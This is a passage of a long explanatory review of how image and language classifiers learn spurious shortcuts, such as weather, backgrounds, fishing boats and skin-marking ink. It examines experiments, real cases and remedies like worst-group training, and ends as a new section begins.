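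## Experiments that build the mistake on purpose

Researchers can deliberately build a collection of photographs in which the weather matches the labels, train a modern network on it and see what the network learns.

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen guesses that a modern network could still learn to detect brightness instead of tanks, but would be considerably less likely to than an early one. The guess is about convolutional networks in 2017 and is based on how engineers usually built and trained them, not on an experiment.

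### Why a modern network might escape

Engineers commonly standardise the pixels before training, which tends to remove differences in overall brightness. They also shift, crop, recolour, brighten or darken copies of each picture and train on those, so that such differences stop being useful clues. Convolutional networks pick up edges and small shapes more readily than an average over the whole picture.

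An engineer with only a few hundred photographs would also rarely train a network from scratch. The normal method is fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large and varied collection, such as ImageNet's million or so pictures in 1,000 categories, and training it a little further on the new task. Branwen argues that few simple shortcuts work across many categories at once, so a pretrained network mostly contains features useful for recognising objects.

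If a network learned brightness anyway, Branwen expects routine checks to reveal it. A map of the pixels that most influenced the answer would not pick out the tank. The army would probably also want to know where in the picture the tank was, and a brightness detector could locate it only by chance.

Whether the first two protections work depends on how they are applied. Suppose three pixels have values of 50, 60 and 70 in a dull photograph and 150, 160 and 170 in a bright one. Subtracting each photograph's own average leaves −10, 0 and 10 in both, which removes the difference in brightness. But engineers often subtract one average calculated over the whole collection. If that average is 110, the dull pixels become −60, −50 and −40 and the bright ones 40, 50 and 60, so they are still 100 apart. Brightening or darkening the copies by up to 10 would not hide a difference that large.

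These two steps also do little to remove other signs of the weather. They would leave sharp shadows and a blue sky, much as Philco's filter would have left shadows, and a network pretrained on varied photographs probably has features that respond to sky. Branwen concludes only that a normally trained network is very unlikely to fail "in this exact way" or to reach deployment if it does, which is easier to defend than a claim that it would never be misled by accidental differences between the photographs.

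### The tank detector, rebuilt

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, tried it with tanks in a post called *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, which reverses the weather in the version they quoted from Fraser. Then they fine-tuned CLIP, a vision model already trained on a huge number of captioned pictures, to tell the two groups apart.

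The post shows 30 of the training pictures, ordered by the model's certainty that they contain a tank, and the tanks and forests are perfectly separated. It then shows 30 pictures chosen at random from a second collection, in which brightness was a less reliable guide. These are no longer perfectly separated, and there are more pictures without a tank at the "tank" end.

So pretraining on varied pictures does not reliably prevent the mistake. The experiment doesn't test Branwen's point about edges, because this version of CLIP is a transformer, not a convolutional network. The post also doesn't describe any standardising or altered copies.

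The post's experiment is weak as a measurement. The post gives neither the number of pictures in either collection nor the model's accuracy on them. It reports no held-out test on the bright tanks and dark forests, although the story is puzzling because the network passes such a test. The failure alone does not prove that the model used brightness, since the two groups of pictures could have differed in other ways. Darkening a picture of a tank and running it through the model again would have been a direct check. Leask and colleagues were also introducing their own remedy, and they needed a model that made the mistake in order to demonstrate it.

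### Birds on the wrong background

Less famous examples provide better measurements. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. Most of the waterbirds are on water and most of the landbirds are on land. The rarest combination, a waterbird on land, appears in 56 of the 4,795 training pictures.

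Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a standard pretrained network, ResNet-50, to tell the two kinds of bird apart. It classified every training picture correctly. It averaged 97.3 per cent on test pictures with the same mixture of backgrounds, but scored 60.0 per cent on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

The average barely reflects this because waterbirds on land make up only about 1.2 per cent of the training pictures. The same thing happened when the task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training pictures showed blond men. The average score was 94.8 per cent, but the worst group's score was 41.1 per cent.

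Still, waterbirds may simply be harder to recognise than landbirds. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, dealt with this by putting the same objects on different backgrounds. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, cut out the objects, and pasted them onto backgrounds from other pictures of the same class and onto backgrounds from randomly chosen classes.

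Comparing two pasted versions matters because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. One of the networks got 96.3 per cent of the original pictures right, 89.9 per cent of those with a new background from the same class, and 75.6 per cent of those with a random background. Accuracy fell by 20.7 points between the first and last figures, but 6.4 of those points were lost just by replacing the background. The other 14.3 were lost because the background no longer indicated the class. Across all the networks tested, this second loss was between 6 and 22 points.

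The networks trained on the whole of ImageNet lost less accuracy than those trained only on the nine classes. That fits Branwen's expectation about large and varied collections. But preliminary tests by Xiao and colleagues supported neither the finer categories nor the larger number of pictures as an explanation.

They also trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such pictures than a network trained on the originals, but somewhat less accurate on the originals. That loss is understandable, because backgrounds help identify objects. Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, still got roughly 40 to 50 per cent right, when guessing would have given 11 per cent.

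Experiments like these are good evidence about cause. Only the background changes, so it must be responsible for any drop in accuracy, and the size of the drop measures how much the network relied on the background. The experiments don't show how often a system in use will encounter a misleading background, because the experimenters choose the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues chose how many waterbirds to put on land. Xiao and colleagues found that a network could be made to misclassify 87.5 per cent of their objects, but only by searching for backgrounds that caused the error.

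Xiao and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to cope better with changed backgrounds, but general gains in accuracy may not solve the problem. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) examined widely used tests of performance in new conditions. It found coherent groups of examples, hidden by the overall averages, for which the usual link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy in new conditions did not hold.

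### When the words match but the meaning does not

Language models of the same period used shortcuts that nobody had planted. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied programs that predict whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could get this right by understanding the sentences, or merely by checking that every word of the second appears in the first. The word-matching rule fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid anybody.

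The standard training collection, MNLI, contained few examples on which the word-overlap shortcut failed. Among examples in which the words overlapped completely, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 in which the second sentence followed from the first and 261 in which it did not. In 133 of the 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a program could handle them with another shortcut based on the word "not". That leaves 128 clear exceptions among 392,702 training examples.

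McCoy and colleagues then wrote a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. In half of them, word overlap gives the right answer, and in the other half the wrong one. They tested four programs, including BERT, then one of the best language models, which scored about 84 per cent on MNLI's own test. All four did very well on the first half. On the second, they mostly scored below 10 per cent, where guessing would have given 50. When the subject and object had changed places, BERT got none of the pairs right.

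People could do the test. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent and online workers 76 per cent, and the workers did about equally well on both halves. BERT also seems to have been able to handle the grammar, since other researchers had found it good at tasks that require telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the failure was largely due to the training examples, which did not show clearly that this grammar mattered.

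They tested that explanation by adding 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS to the training data. Most of the programs then did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on the ordinary test hardly changed. At least for this mistake, the result counts against the Dreyfuses' view that only a brain-like network would generalise as people do, because adding examples was enough to correct most of the programs without changing their architecture.

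But BERT could also learn a new shortcut from the exceptions. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues left some kinds of sentence out of the added data. BERT then got 0 per cent on passive sentences that did imply the second sentence, probably because the passives in the added data did not. It may have learned to answer no whenever the first sentence was passive.

HANS is closer to the tank story than Waterbirds is in one respect, because the people who collected MNLI did not intend the link between overlapping words and the answer, just as the army did not intend the link between tanks and weather. The low scores on HANS still don't show how well a model performs in everyday use, since half of the test consists of sentences chosen so that the rule fails.

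### Vision-language models

ResNet-50 and BERT are now old. Vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, are trained on far larger and more varied datasets. If Branwen is right that varied training data makes models rely less on shortcuts, these newer models should do better.

They still have the problem to some extent. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on pictures that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object. The model reported the absent object in 61.2 per cent of the pictures that showed only a background, and in 64.8 per cent of those in which the object had been painted out. Further training meant to break these associations reduced the rates to between 12 and 23 per cent. The model was LLaVA-1.6-7B, a small open model from 2024, so the figures may not apply to the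 much stronger models of late 2026.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested more models, 15 in all, including some of the leading commercial ones of the time. It collected questions about real pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept those where a misleading association seemed to be the cause, checking this partly with artificial versions of the pictures. The final set covered 124 kinds of association, with one realistic question and ten artificial ones for each. The best model scored 37.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised performance to 78.4 per cent, apparently even for associations absent from the training examples.

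The developers kept only questions that another model had answered incorrectly, so the first figure doesn't mean that these models fail on most pictures. The improvement is more informative because it suggests that practice with many known shortcuts helps with unfamiliar ones, which had been true of BERT only some of the time.

Other tests also found models relying on surroundings or wording. Google DeepMind (2025) compared how people and vision models chose the odd one out among three pictures. In one set, most people picked a starfish and most models picked a cat, because the models gave more weight to superficial features such as background colour and texture. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) found that object recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, a measure of how unrelated things are in meaning. The control images showed cut-out objects on plain black, plain white or random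 noise, to test how much the models could recognise from the object alone.

*PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish a caption that clashes with its picture for effect from one that simply doesn't belong to it. All the models but one did better when they could not see the picture. They apparently relied mainly on a shortcut in the text, the style of the captions, and their scores fell sharply when the experimenters added misleading cues and hid helpful ones. A high score was therefore poor evidence that a model was using the pictures.

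### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training reduces the average error, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' remedy reduces the error of whichever group is doing worst.

First, somebody sorts the training pictures into groups by both the right answer and the suspected confound. Waterbirds has four groups, one for each kind of bird on each background. The computer gives every group the same importance at first. It then takes a picture, measures the network's error on it, and increases the importance of that picture's group by an amount that depends on the error. It rescales the importances so that they add up to one again, then adjusts the network's weights in the usual way, but by more when the picture's group is more important. It repeats these steps many times.

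Suppose each of the four groups starts with an importance of 0.25, and the network makes an error of 2 on a waterbird on land. With a step size of 0.1, the computer multiplies that group's importance by e<sup>0.1 × 2</sup>, or about 1.22. After rescaling, the group's importance is about 0.29 and each of the others' is about 0.24. An error of only 0.1 would have raised it to about 0.252. Groups that the network keeps getting wrong therefore gain influence over what it learns.

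This was not enough on its own. A large network can memorise all its training pictures, including the 56 exceptions, which leaves no error to correct in any group. Sagawa and colleagues had to prevent memorisation, either by making the penalty on large weights 10,000 times its usual size or by stopping the training early. The table gives the results on Waterbirds test pictures.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
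|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, with a large penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| Worst-group | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Worst-group, with a large penalty | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The same precautions that helped worst-group training made ordinary training much worse for the rarest birds. A network that cannot memorise the exceptions has to get some pictures wrong, and if only the average matters, those will be the rare ones, because they affect the average least. Bombari and Mondelli's theorem about penalties and spurious features is consistent with this. Between the first row and the third, the average score fell by less than four points while the worst group's score fell from 60.0 to 6.7 per cent, a drop that an engineer who looked only at the average column would miss.

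After a wider search for good settings, Sagawa and colleagues raised accuracy on the worst group to 91.4 per cent, with an average of 93.5 per cent. A simpler method, showing the network equal numbers of examples from each group, reached 88.0 per cent on the worst group. But on MNLI, the simpler method left worst-group accuracy slightly lower than ordinary training did, while worst-group training raised it by about 11 points.

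All this requires people to suspect the right confound in advance and mark it on every training picture, as well as on the pictures they use to choose the settings. Sagawa and colleagues' additional experiments suggest that this can work even when the groups are somewhat wrong, but in the tank story someone in the army would still have had to think of the weather.

### When there are no exceptions

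Worst-group training also needs some pictures in each group. In the story, two of the four groups are empty. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, created the same situation by removing every exception from the Waterbirds training pictures but keeping them in the test. With ordinary training, accuracy was 7.0 per cent on the worst group, and the average of 60.5 per cent was not far from the Pentagon's result. With worst-group training, accuracy on the worst group was 47.1 per cent, still slightly below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

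Lee and colleagues' own method gives one network two outputs, both trained to match the labels on the training pictures. Training also pushes the outputs to be statistically independent on a second, unlabelled set of pictures that contains exceptions, so that knowing one output does not help predict the other. One output may then come to depend on the bird and the other on the background. A person labels a few of the pictures on which the outputs disagree most, and the computer keeps the output that got more of them right. With 16 such labels, the worst group's score was 82.4 per cent.

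Aligned AI took this approach to correcting its tank detector. Leask and colleagues' algorithm produced a second classifier that fitted the same labels, and they compared the two classifiers by looking at the unlabelled pictures on which these disagreed most. They report that the second one separated the tanks correctly, but they again used 30 pictures and gave no accuracy figure. The company's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* gives an accuracy of 0.925, but for different data, in which the rival rules concerned emotion and text.

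*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version and tests it on six datasets with no exceptions in the labelled examples. Requiring independence works best if the two rules disagree on half of the new pictures, but they may not. The new method instead finds the pictures on which the two outputs already disagree most and trains the outputs to disagree more confidently on those. The user only has to supply a minimum for how often the rules disagree, but a version that assumed at least 50 per cent performed poorly when the true rate was lower. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* also found that methods of this family are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabelled pictures.

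With such a method, nobody in the army would have needed to think of the weather beforehand. The researchers would still have needed photographs of tanks in the other kind of weather, though these could have been unlabelled. In the story, the Pentagon took the first such photographs.

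## Shortcuts found in working research and medical systems

Researchers deliberately put shortcuts into Waterbirds and the rebuilt tank detector, whereas the army in the story made its mistake by accident. A closer parallel would be a team that collected pictures in good faith, got a high score and only later found out what its program was responding to. Several researchers have reported doing this, and others have found possible shortcuts in other people's programs, including a commercial one for detecting skin cancer.

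These reports establish different things about confounds. A confound is *readable* if a program could extract it from the pictures and use it to predict the right answer. The program *uses* the confound if changing it alone changes the program's answers. The confound is *harmful* if the program makes more mistakes wherever the confound no longer goes together with the right answer. The weather in the tank story meets all three conditions, but a confound can meet one without meeting the others. A network may not use a readable confound, or may use one without making more mistakes as long as the confound stays as reliable as it was in training.

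### Bubbles in the alcohol

Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University wanted to automate a test of stream health. Biologists net insect larvae from a stream and count the species. The counts show which pollutants have been in the water, according to Dietterich (2024) in *AI in Open Worlds*. Identifying the larvae takes years of experience, so the group trained a program to tell 54 kinds apart, using photographs it took of specimens that entomologists had collected.

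*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes Dietterich's account of what went wrong. The insect specimens were stored in vials, and the vials were kept in boxes sorted by class. Student workers photographed the specimens one box at a time. The insects were in alcohol, where bubbles formed, and the bubbles differed from day to day. The classifier performed surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that most affect the output, showed that the classifier's output depended on the bubbles and not on the insects.

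This case matches the tank story very closely because the photographers' schedule determined both which class they photographed and how the alcohol looked. A held-out test set would have contained the same bubbles as the training photographs.

The group's published precautions included fixing the lighting, focus and exposure. It also kept all photographs of each insect in either the training set or the test set, so that a program could not score by recognising an individual it had already seen. But this separation did not stop a program from using bubbles as a cue, because different insects from the same box would be in similar alcohol.

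The published procedure should have removed most of the bubbles, because a computer cut each insect out of its background before classification. Dietterich does not say which classifier relied on them, so it may have been one that worked from full photographs. Oregon State University's *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science* describes the apparatus used for an earlier collection of stoneflies. The machine pumped each specimen along a plastic tube of alcohol to a microscope, where a jet turned it for the camera.

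Dietterich gives no figures for the mistake. His 2024 slides give an accuracy of about 90 per cent on the 54 kinds and don't mention bubbles, so it is unclear whether any published score depended on them. He also doesn't report a test on insects rephotographed on another day. Still, if the classifier ignored the specimens, it could hardly have worked on new ones.

According to the slides, the classifier was unusable for a different reason. The United States has about 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and a net also brings up leaves and trash. A program that can identify only 54 kinds has to detect when an object is not one of them. In 2011 the group estimated an equal error rate of 20 per cent for this task, meaning that when the program was set to make both kinds of mistake equally often, it rejected a fifth of the familiar insects and accepted a fifth of the unfamiliar ones. Correcting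 the bubbles alone would therefore not have made the classifier ready for use.

Dietterich's lesson was to randomise always, "even if you don't know what you are controlling for". The published collection has 3,394 specimens, or about 63 of each kind. If the students photographed 63 insects a day, working box by box, each kind would have its own day and its own bubbles. If they instead drew the vials at random from all the boxes, a day's work would include on average just over one insect of each kind, and the bubbles would be almost no help in telling the kinds apart.

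Shuffling vials works even if nobody has thought of the confound, unlike photographing tanks in both kinds of weather. This answers much of the Dreyfuses' argument about further coincidences. But shuffling works only on differences that arise after it. If one species had come from a muddy stream and another from a clear one, shuffling the vials would not have separated the mud from the species.

### Animals against a blur

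In the doctoral dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, Landecker (2014) reports a subtler case involving HMAX, a network modelled on the visual cortex. Some of its layers compare patches of the picture with stored patterns, and the layers between them keep only the strongest match in each neighbourhood. A simple classifier then makes the decision.

The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. Half of the 1,200 photographs did, and the animals and scenery varied widely. Landecker's version of HMAX got about 78 per cent of the test photographs right, close to the 80 per cent that HMAX's developers had achieved.

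Landecker's dissertation describes a method for finding which pixels were responsible for a classification. It divides the classifier's final score among the units that produced it, according to how much each one contributed. It then divides each unit's share among the units below, and so on down to the pixels. In some correctly classified photographs, the pixels that counted most towards "animal" were on the animal, while in others they were in the background.

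Landecker looked through the collection again and noticed that many of the animal photographs had blurry backgrounds, while those without animals tended to be in focus everywhere. Professional photographers had taken them all, and a photographer who focuses on an animal often leaves the background out of focus.

The evidence that HMAX used the background is fairly good, though Landecker's method is only approximate for this network. The method's mathematical guarantees apply to networks whose units add up their inputs, which HMAX's pattern-matching units don't do. Landecker checked the approximation on simple drawn shapes, and it picked out the right ones.

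The evidence that the network used blur in particular is weaker. Landecker did not sharpen the backgrounds of the animal photographs, or blur the others, to see whether the answers changed. The backgrounds may also have differed in other ways, such as how much grass they contained. The dissertation shows with some confidence that the network used something in the background, and it suggests blur as a possible cue, but it does not establish that blur was what the network used. It also reports no test on photographs from another source, so it does not measure any harm from relying on the background.

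A second experiment gives a rough idea of how often this happened in an easier task. Landecker trained the same kind of network to tell chairs from dalmatians, using 30 training pictures of each, and it got 94 per cent of the test pictures right on average. Landecker checked 60 test pictures by eye and judged that in five of them, about 8 per cent, the background had contributed more than the object to a correct answer.

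HMAX had done about as well on the animal photographs as people who saw each one only very briefly, and its developers took this as evidence that it works like the visual cortex. Landecker objected that a network which answers from the background is probably not doing what a mammal does. This is a good objection, but it would be stronger if someone had shown that people don't use the blur when they only glimpse a picture. If they do use it, HMAX might resemble the visual cortex more closely than Landecker thought, though the resemblance would have less to do with recognising animals.

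The shortcut in HMAX cast doubt on a conclusion about brains, but it posed no financial or military risk to the model's users. Testing on new photographs might not have exposed it. Other professional photographers probably blur their backgrounds too, so the network might have kept scoring 78 per cent on their work.

### The boat and the fish

The best measurements come from a competition that the conservation charity The Nature Conservancy sponsored in 2016 and 2017 on Kaggle, a website where people compete to solve data problems. The aim was to identify fish in video from cameras on fishing vessels, which people had to review by hand. Identifying the catch helps governments to manage stocks and to check that crews are landing permitted fish such as tuna and not protected animals such as sharks.

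Entrants received 3,792 labelled pictures in eight classes: six kinds of fish, "other" and "no fish". Many were almost identical, successive frames of the same video. The first stage of the contest had 1,000 test pictures, and the second added about 12,000 more, which the organisers released only in the last week.

In *What I've learned from Kaggle's fisheries competition* (2017), Gidi Shperber describes a surprising result that entrants discussed during the contest. A standard network pretrained on ImageNet, with a little further training, classified around 99 per cent of randomly held-out pictures correctly. It did much less well, though still reasonably well, on the contest's first-stage pictures. When Shperber and a partner held out all the pictures from one boat and trained on the rest, accuracy fell to hardly better than guessing.

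This comparison is the most useful evidence in any of the accidental cases because the pictures, labels and type of network stayed the same and only the way of dividing the pictures changed. It shows that the network had learned almost nothing about fish that it could apply on a new boat.

Shperber identified the boat as the "leak", a feature that gives away the answer in the training data, but two faults could have produced the fall. The network may have learned which fish each boat usually caught, or it may have memorised scenes and so given a held-out frame the same label as a training frame taken moments earlier. Leaving out a boat removes both clues at once. The first-stage pictures help to separate them, because they showed the same boats as the training data but presumably fewer near-copies of training frames. The network's score on them lay between the other two, so both faults were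 probably at work.

The tank story has only one of these problems. The army's held-out photographs were different from its training photographs, whereas a video frame nearly identical to a training frame has not really been held out. A better random test that kept each stretch of video together would have exposed the memorising, but not the reliance on the boats.

Another entrant's write-up, *Feedback on the nc-fish Kaggle competition* (2017), also says that the network tended to recognise the boat more than the fish. It says the results looked good because the entrant's own test and the first stage had the same boats as the training pictures. Of the 391 entrants left at the end, this one ranked 91st on the first-stage pictures and 321st on the full set, which included new boats.

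The leading scores got much worse too. An entry's score was the average, across the pictures, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the right class, so a lower score is better. A score of *s* corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−*s*</sup> for the right answer.

| Entry | First-stage score | Typical probability given to the right class | Final score | Typical probability given to the right class |
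|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader at that stage | about 0.2 | 82% | 1.06 | 35% |
| Shperber and partner | about 1.3 | 27% | 1.8 | 17% |
| Equal chances for all eight classes | 2.08 | 12.5% | 2.08 | 12.5% |

The organisers' benchmark, a sample entry supplied at the start, finished 30th. The table makes the effect of the boats look somewhat larger than it was, because most of the about 2,300 people who took part in the first stage had dropped out by then. Shperber thinks many gave up because their scores looked poor beside the leaders'.

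Shperber's own team was one of them. It had moved to a sounder plan, in which one program finds the fish and a second identifies it from the cropped picture. The plan did not do well on the first-stage leaderboard, so the two abandoned it about a week before the end. The misleading test therefore failed to catch the shortcut, rewarded entrants for relying on the boat and discouraged at least one team that was trying to stop.

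The entrant who finished eighth knew about the boats, had seen an attention map highlight things other than fish, and had built a system that cropped the fish out. But when the system was unsure where the fish was, the entrant mixed in a prediction from the whole picture, reasoning that the boat was at least some guide to the catch. The mixture improved the results on the entrant's own test and in the first stage, but performed disastrously on the new boats. Cropping didn't fully solve the problem either. Of three standard programs for locating objects, one still found most of the fish on unfamiliar boats, but the other two failed badly.

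Even if the authorities only watched boats that were in the training data, the boat would be an unreliable clue for detecting sharks. A camera meant to catch a crew landing sharks has to work when a tuna boat lands one, and in that case the boat points to the wrong answer. The boat might still be a fair clue for counting the total catch.

### Ink, rulers and hospital labels

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes an example from work that Dan Piponi gave in 2017. Different hospitals specialised in different injuries, so a network meant to diagnose X-rays used the annotations on them to identify the hospital. Piponi's remark is a single sentence with no figures, and he does not explain how anyone knew the network was doing this or how it performed elsewhere. Shperber's test would apply here, with one hospital held out instead of one boat.

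Winkler and colleagues (2019), whose work Branwen summarises, directly checked whether a network used a shortcut, which Landecker's study of blur did not do. They gave Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial network for detecting skin cancer, photographs of the same growths with and without the purple ink that doctors sometimes use to mark them. The network was more likely to call a growth malignant when the ink was present. Since the growth itself had not changed, the ink is the obvious explanation.

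Esteva and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier that performed well on independent test sets. Their paper doesn't mention rulers, but according to press coverage, the classifier was more likely to call a growth malignant if the picture included a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only the growths that worry them, so rulers appeared more often in photographs of cancer. Branwen notes that it is unclear how the researchers detected this or what they did about it.

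Branwen doubts that either case is a fault. The collections of skin photographs are realistic and already include ink, so a program that responds to ink may be picking up the doctor's concern. Branwen argues that this is desirable if it makes the program more accurate on real cases, and that dermatologists will keep measuring worrying growths. Ink would do harm only if the training photographs had too much or too little of it, or if hospitals used it differently, and a comparison of marked and unmarked photographs does not show that either is true.

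The objection is right about what Winkler and colleagues' comparison can show, but it leaves something out, as an example illustrates. Suppose 1,000 patients at a clinic each have one growth, and the doctors mark 80 of the 100 cancers and 180 of the 900 harmless growths.

| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 180 | 720 |
| Share that are cancer | 31% | 2.7% |

Ink is an excellent clue here, since a marked growth is more than eleven times as likely to be cancer as an unmarked one.

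In a clinic where nurses mark every growth before photographing it, the ink no longer means anything, but a program that had learned only from this table would put everyone's chance of cancer at 31 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. In a clinic that never uses ink, or for people who photograph themselves at home, it would put everyone's chance at 2.7 per cent and miss cancers. A real program would also use the growth's appearance, so its errors would be smaller but in the same directions.

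A second problem would remain even if every clinic used ink in the same way. The 20 unmarked cancers are the ones the doctors overlooked, and those patients have the most to gain from a second opinion. But the absence of ink makes the program more likely to repeat the doctor's mistake. Copying the doctors can therefore make a program less useful even as it improves average accuracy.

### A trial that would settle the question

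Branwen proposes a field trial in which several hospitals would use the program and researchers would follow up every case to find out which growths were malignant. If the program did considerably worse than in its original tests, something would be wrong, possibly because of the ink.

Following up every case is essential because if doctors took biopsies only of growths that they or the program suspected, nobody would count the cancers that both had missed. But a trial like this could not show much about the effect of ink. Accuracy might fall because of a different camera or a different mixture of patients, and a steady score could hide the overlooked cancers.

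A small addition would fix this. Staff in each hospital would photograph every growth before anybody marked or measured it, and again afterwards. They would also record the doctor's judgement before showing the doctor the program's. The program would classify both photographs, and the researchers would compare its answers with the diagnosis established by follow-up. The hospitals should include some that use a lot of ink and some that use very little, and none should have supplied training pictures.

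If the program did better with the marked photographs in every hospital, Branwen would be right that the ink is useful evidence. If it did worse with them in hospitals that mark freely, the ink would be harmful there. The researchers could also count how many cancers the program found among the growths that doctors had judged harmless. That figure matters most for a program meant to help doctors, and overall accuracy does not show it.

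### How close these come to the tank story

Branwen remarks that standard held-out data exposed most of the real cases listed in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, and that these cases are arguably not the tank story. The best-documented cases don't fit this description. Dietterich found the bubbles with a saliency map, after the classifier had seemed surprisingly good. In the fisheries contest, the ordinary held-out test gave 99 per cent, and only a test on a different boat showed the fault. Landecker's animal detector also scored as well on its held-out test as its developers had led people to expect. The contest's second-stage data was held out in the sense that entrants had not seen it, but the organisers had included new boats, so it was much more like the Pentagon's photographs than like the researchers' second hundred.

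The insect case is the closest match to the tank story, because the confound came entirely from the order in which the photographs were taken and the classifier ignored the insects. The fisheries contest comes next and has much better figures, though memorised frames accounted for part of the failure. The organisers' test on new boats corresponds to the Pentagon's test in the story. The blurred backgrounds resemble Minsky's version, in which the difference lay in how people had made the pictures, but the score of 78 per cent is far below the story's perfect one. The ink and the rulers are the least similar because, unlike the clouds in the tank story, they reflect a doctor's judgement about the patient.

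Some suspected cases have even less evidence behind them. In 2016 Wu and Zhang reported that a network could tell from standardised portraits whether somebody was a criminal. After harsh criticism they explained that the criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. A network could probably detect such an obvious difference between the two groups. Branwen is highly sceptical of the result but knows of no direct replication, so nobody has shown that this network used the difference.

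The builders or the contest's organisers caught the faults in the insect and fisheries programs before anyone relied on them. Branwen's list also includes a failure in the field, which involved real tanks but no computer. During the Second World War, the Soviet army used its own tanks to train dogs to attack tanks. In battle the dogs went for Soviet tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they had learned to recognise the smell of Soviet diesel, whereas German tanks ran on petrol. This was one of several reasons the programme failed.

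In June 2015, Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Google did not explain the cause. Branwen suggests that the training pictures may have included too few dark faces, or that the measure of error may have treated this mistake as no worse than any other, which would be a wrongly specified objective. Either way, the incident is evidence that a deployed classifier caused serious harm, but not that it used a shortcut.

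Branwen expects dataset bias to limit itself in a system that keeps learning, because each mistake supplies a new example that contradicts the shortcut. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and corrects the label. A Google user who sees an offensive caption will complain at once, but a patient whose cancer the program missed may not find out for months, and by then nobody may connect the diagnosis with the photograph. On a fishing boat, inspectors who watched only the footage the program had flagged would never see the shark it had labelled as tuna.

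## Reviews and measurements of how common the problem is

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen thinks that failures caused by dataset bias are neither very common nor very serious. Branwen grants that a biased dataset must occasionally produce a network that fails badly in practice, but points out that people routinely apply networks in very different contexts quite successfully. If the problem were serious and common, Branwen argues, people could cite plenty of deployed systems that dataset bias had made entirely useless, and would not have to repeat a fictional story.

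"Entirely useless" is a strict standard. A program can lose a lot of its accuracy in a new setting and still do much better than guessing, so the estimate of how common the problem is depends partly on how large a loss counts.

### Cars in six collections

The 2011 study by Torralba and Efros was one of the most relevant papers Branwen had read on the question. They trained a program on each of six photograph collections, all of which included cars, and tested it on the other five. The programs were support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, not neural networks. Branwen cites the program trained on ImageNet, whose accuracy fell from 57 per cent on that collection to 36 per cent on PASCAL, another standard collection. He finds it somewhat reassuring that no program's performance fell to near zero.

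These figures are average precision, not accuracy. The program ranks the test pictures by its confidence that they contain a car. For each picture that does contain a car, the researchers work out what share of the pictures ranked at or above it contain cars, and then average the shares. If two pictures contain cars and the program ranks them first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 83 per cent. A random ranking would score about 5 per cent, because 50 of the 1,050 test pictures contained cars. A few programs scored close to that. One trained on a collection called LabelMe to find people scored 6.3 per cent on ImageNet, where a program trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 per cent.

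But the fall from 57 to 36 is a poor example of dataset bias, as a comparison with the program trained on PASCAL shows.

| Training pictures | Score on ImageNet cars | Score on PASCAL cars |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 36.0 |
| PASCAL | 43.9 | 35.2 |

A fair comparison keeps the test pictures the same and changes the training pictures. On PASCAL's test pictures, the program trained on PASCAL did no better than the one trained on ImageNet, so PASCAL's test was harder. The bias appears on ImageNet's test pictures, where the program trained on PASCAL scored 13.5 points less than the one trained on ImageNet. Across the six car tests, programs averaged 53.4 on the collection they had trained on and 27.5 on the others. Torralba and Efros thought one of the six collections, Caltech-101, was so biased that researchers should have retired it long ago, but a large gap remains without it, with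 averages of 44.6 and 24.7.

In another experiment, Torralba and Efros kept each collection's own cars but took the pictures without cars from all six collections. This is somewhat like testing the army's network on its own tanks and somebody else's forests. Scores fell by 16 to 20 per cent for three of the collections. They did not fall for ImageNet, and Torralba and Efros attributed this to the variety of its pictures without cars. That fits Branwen's view that large, varied collections offer some protection.

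### New photographs for an old test

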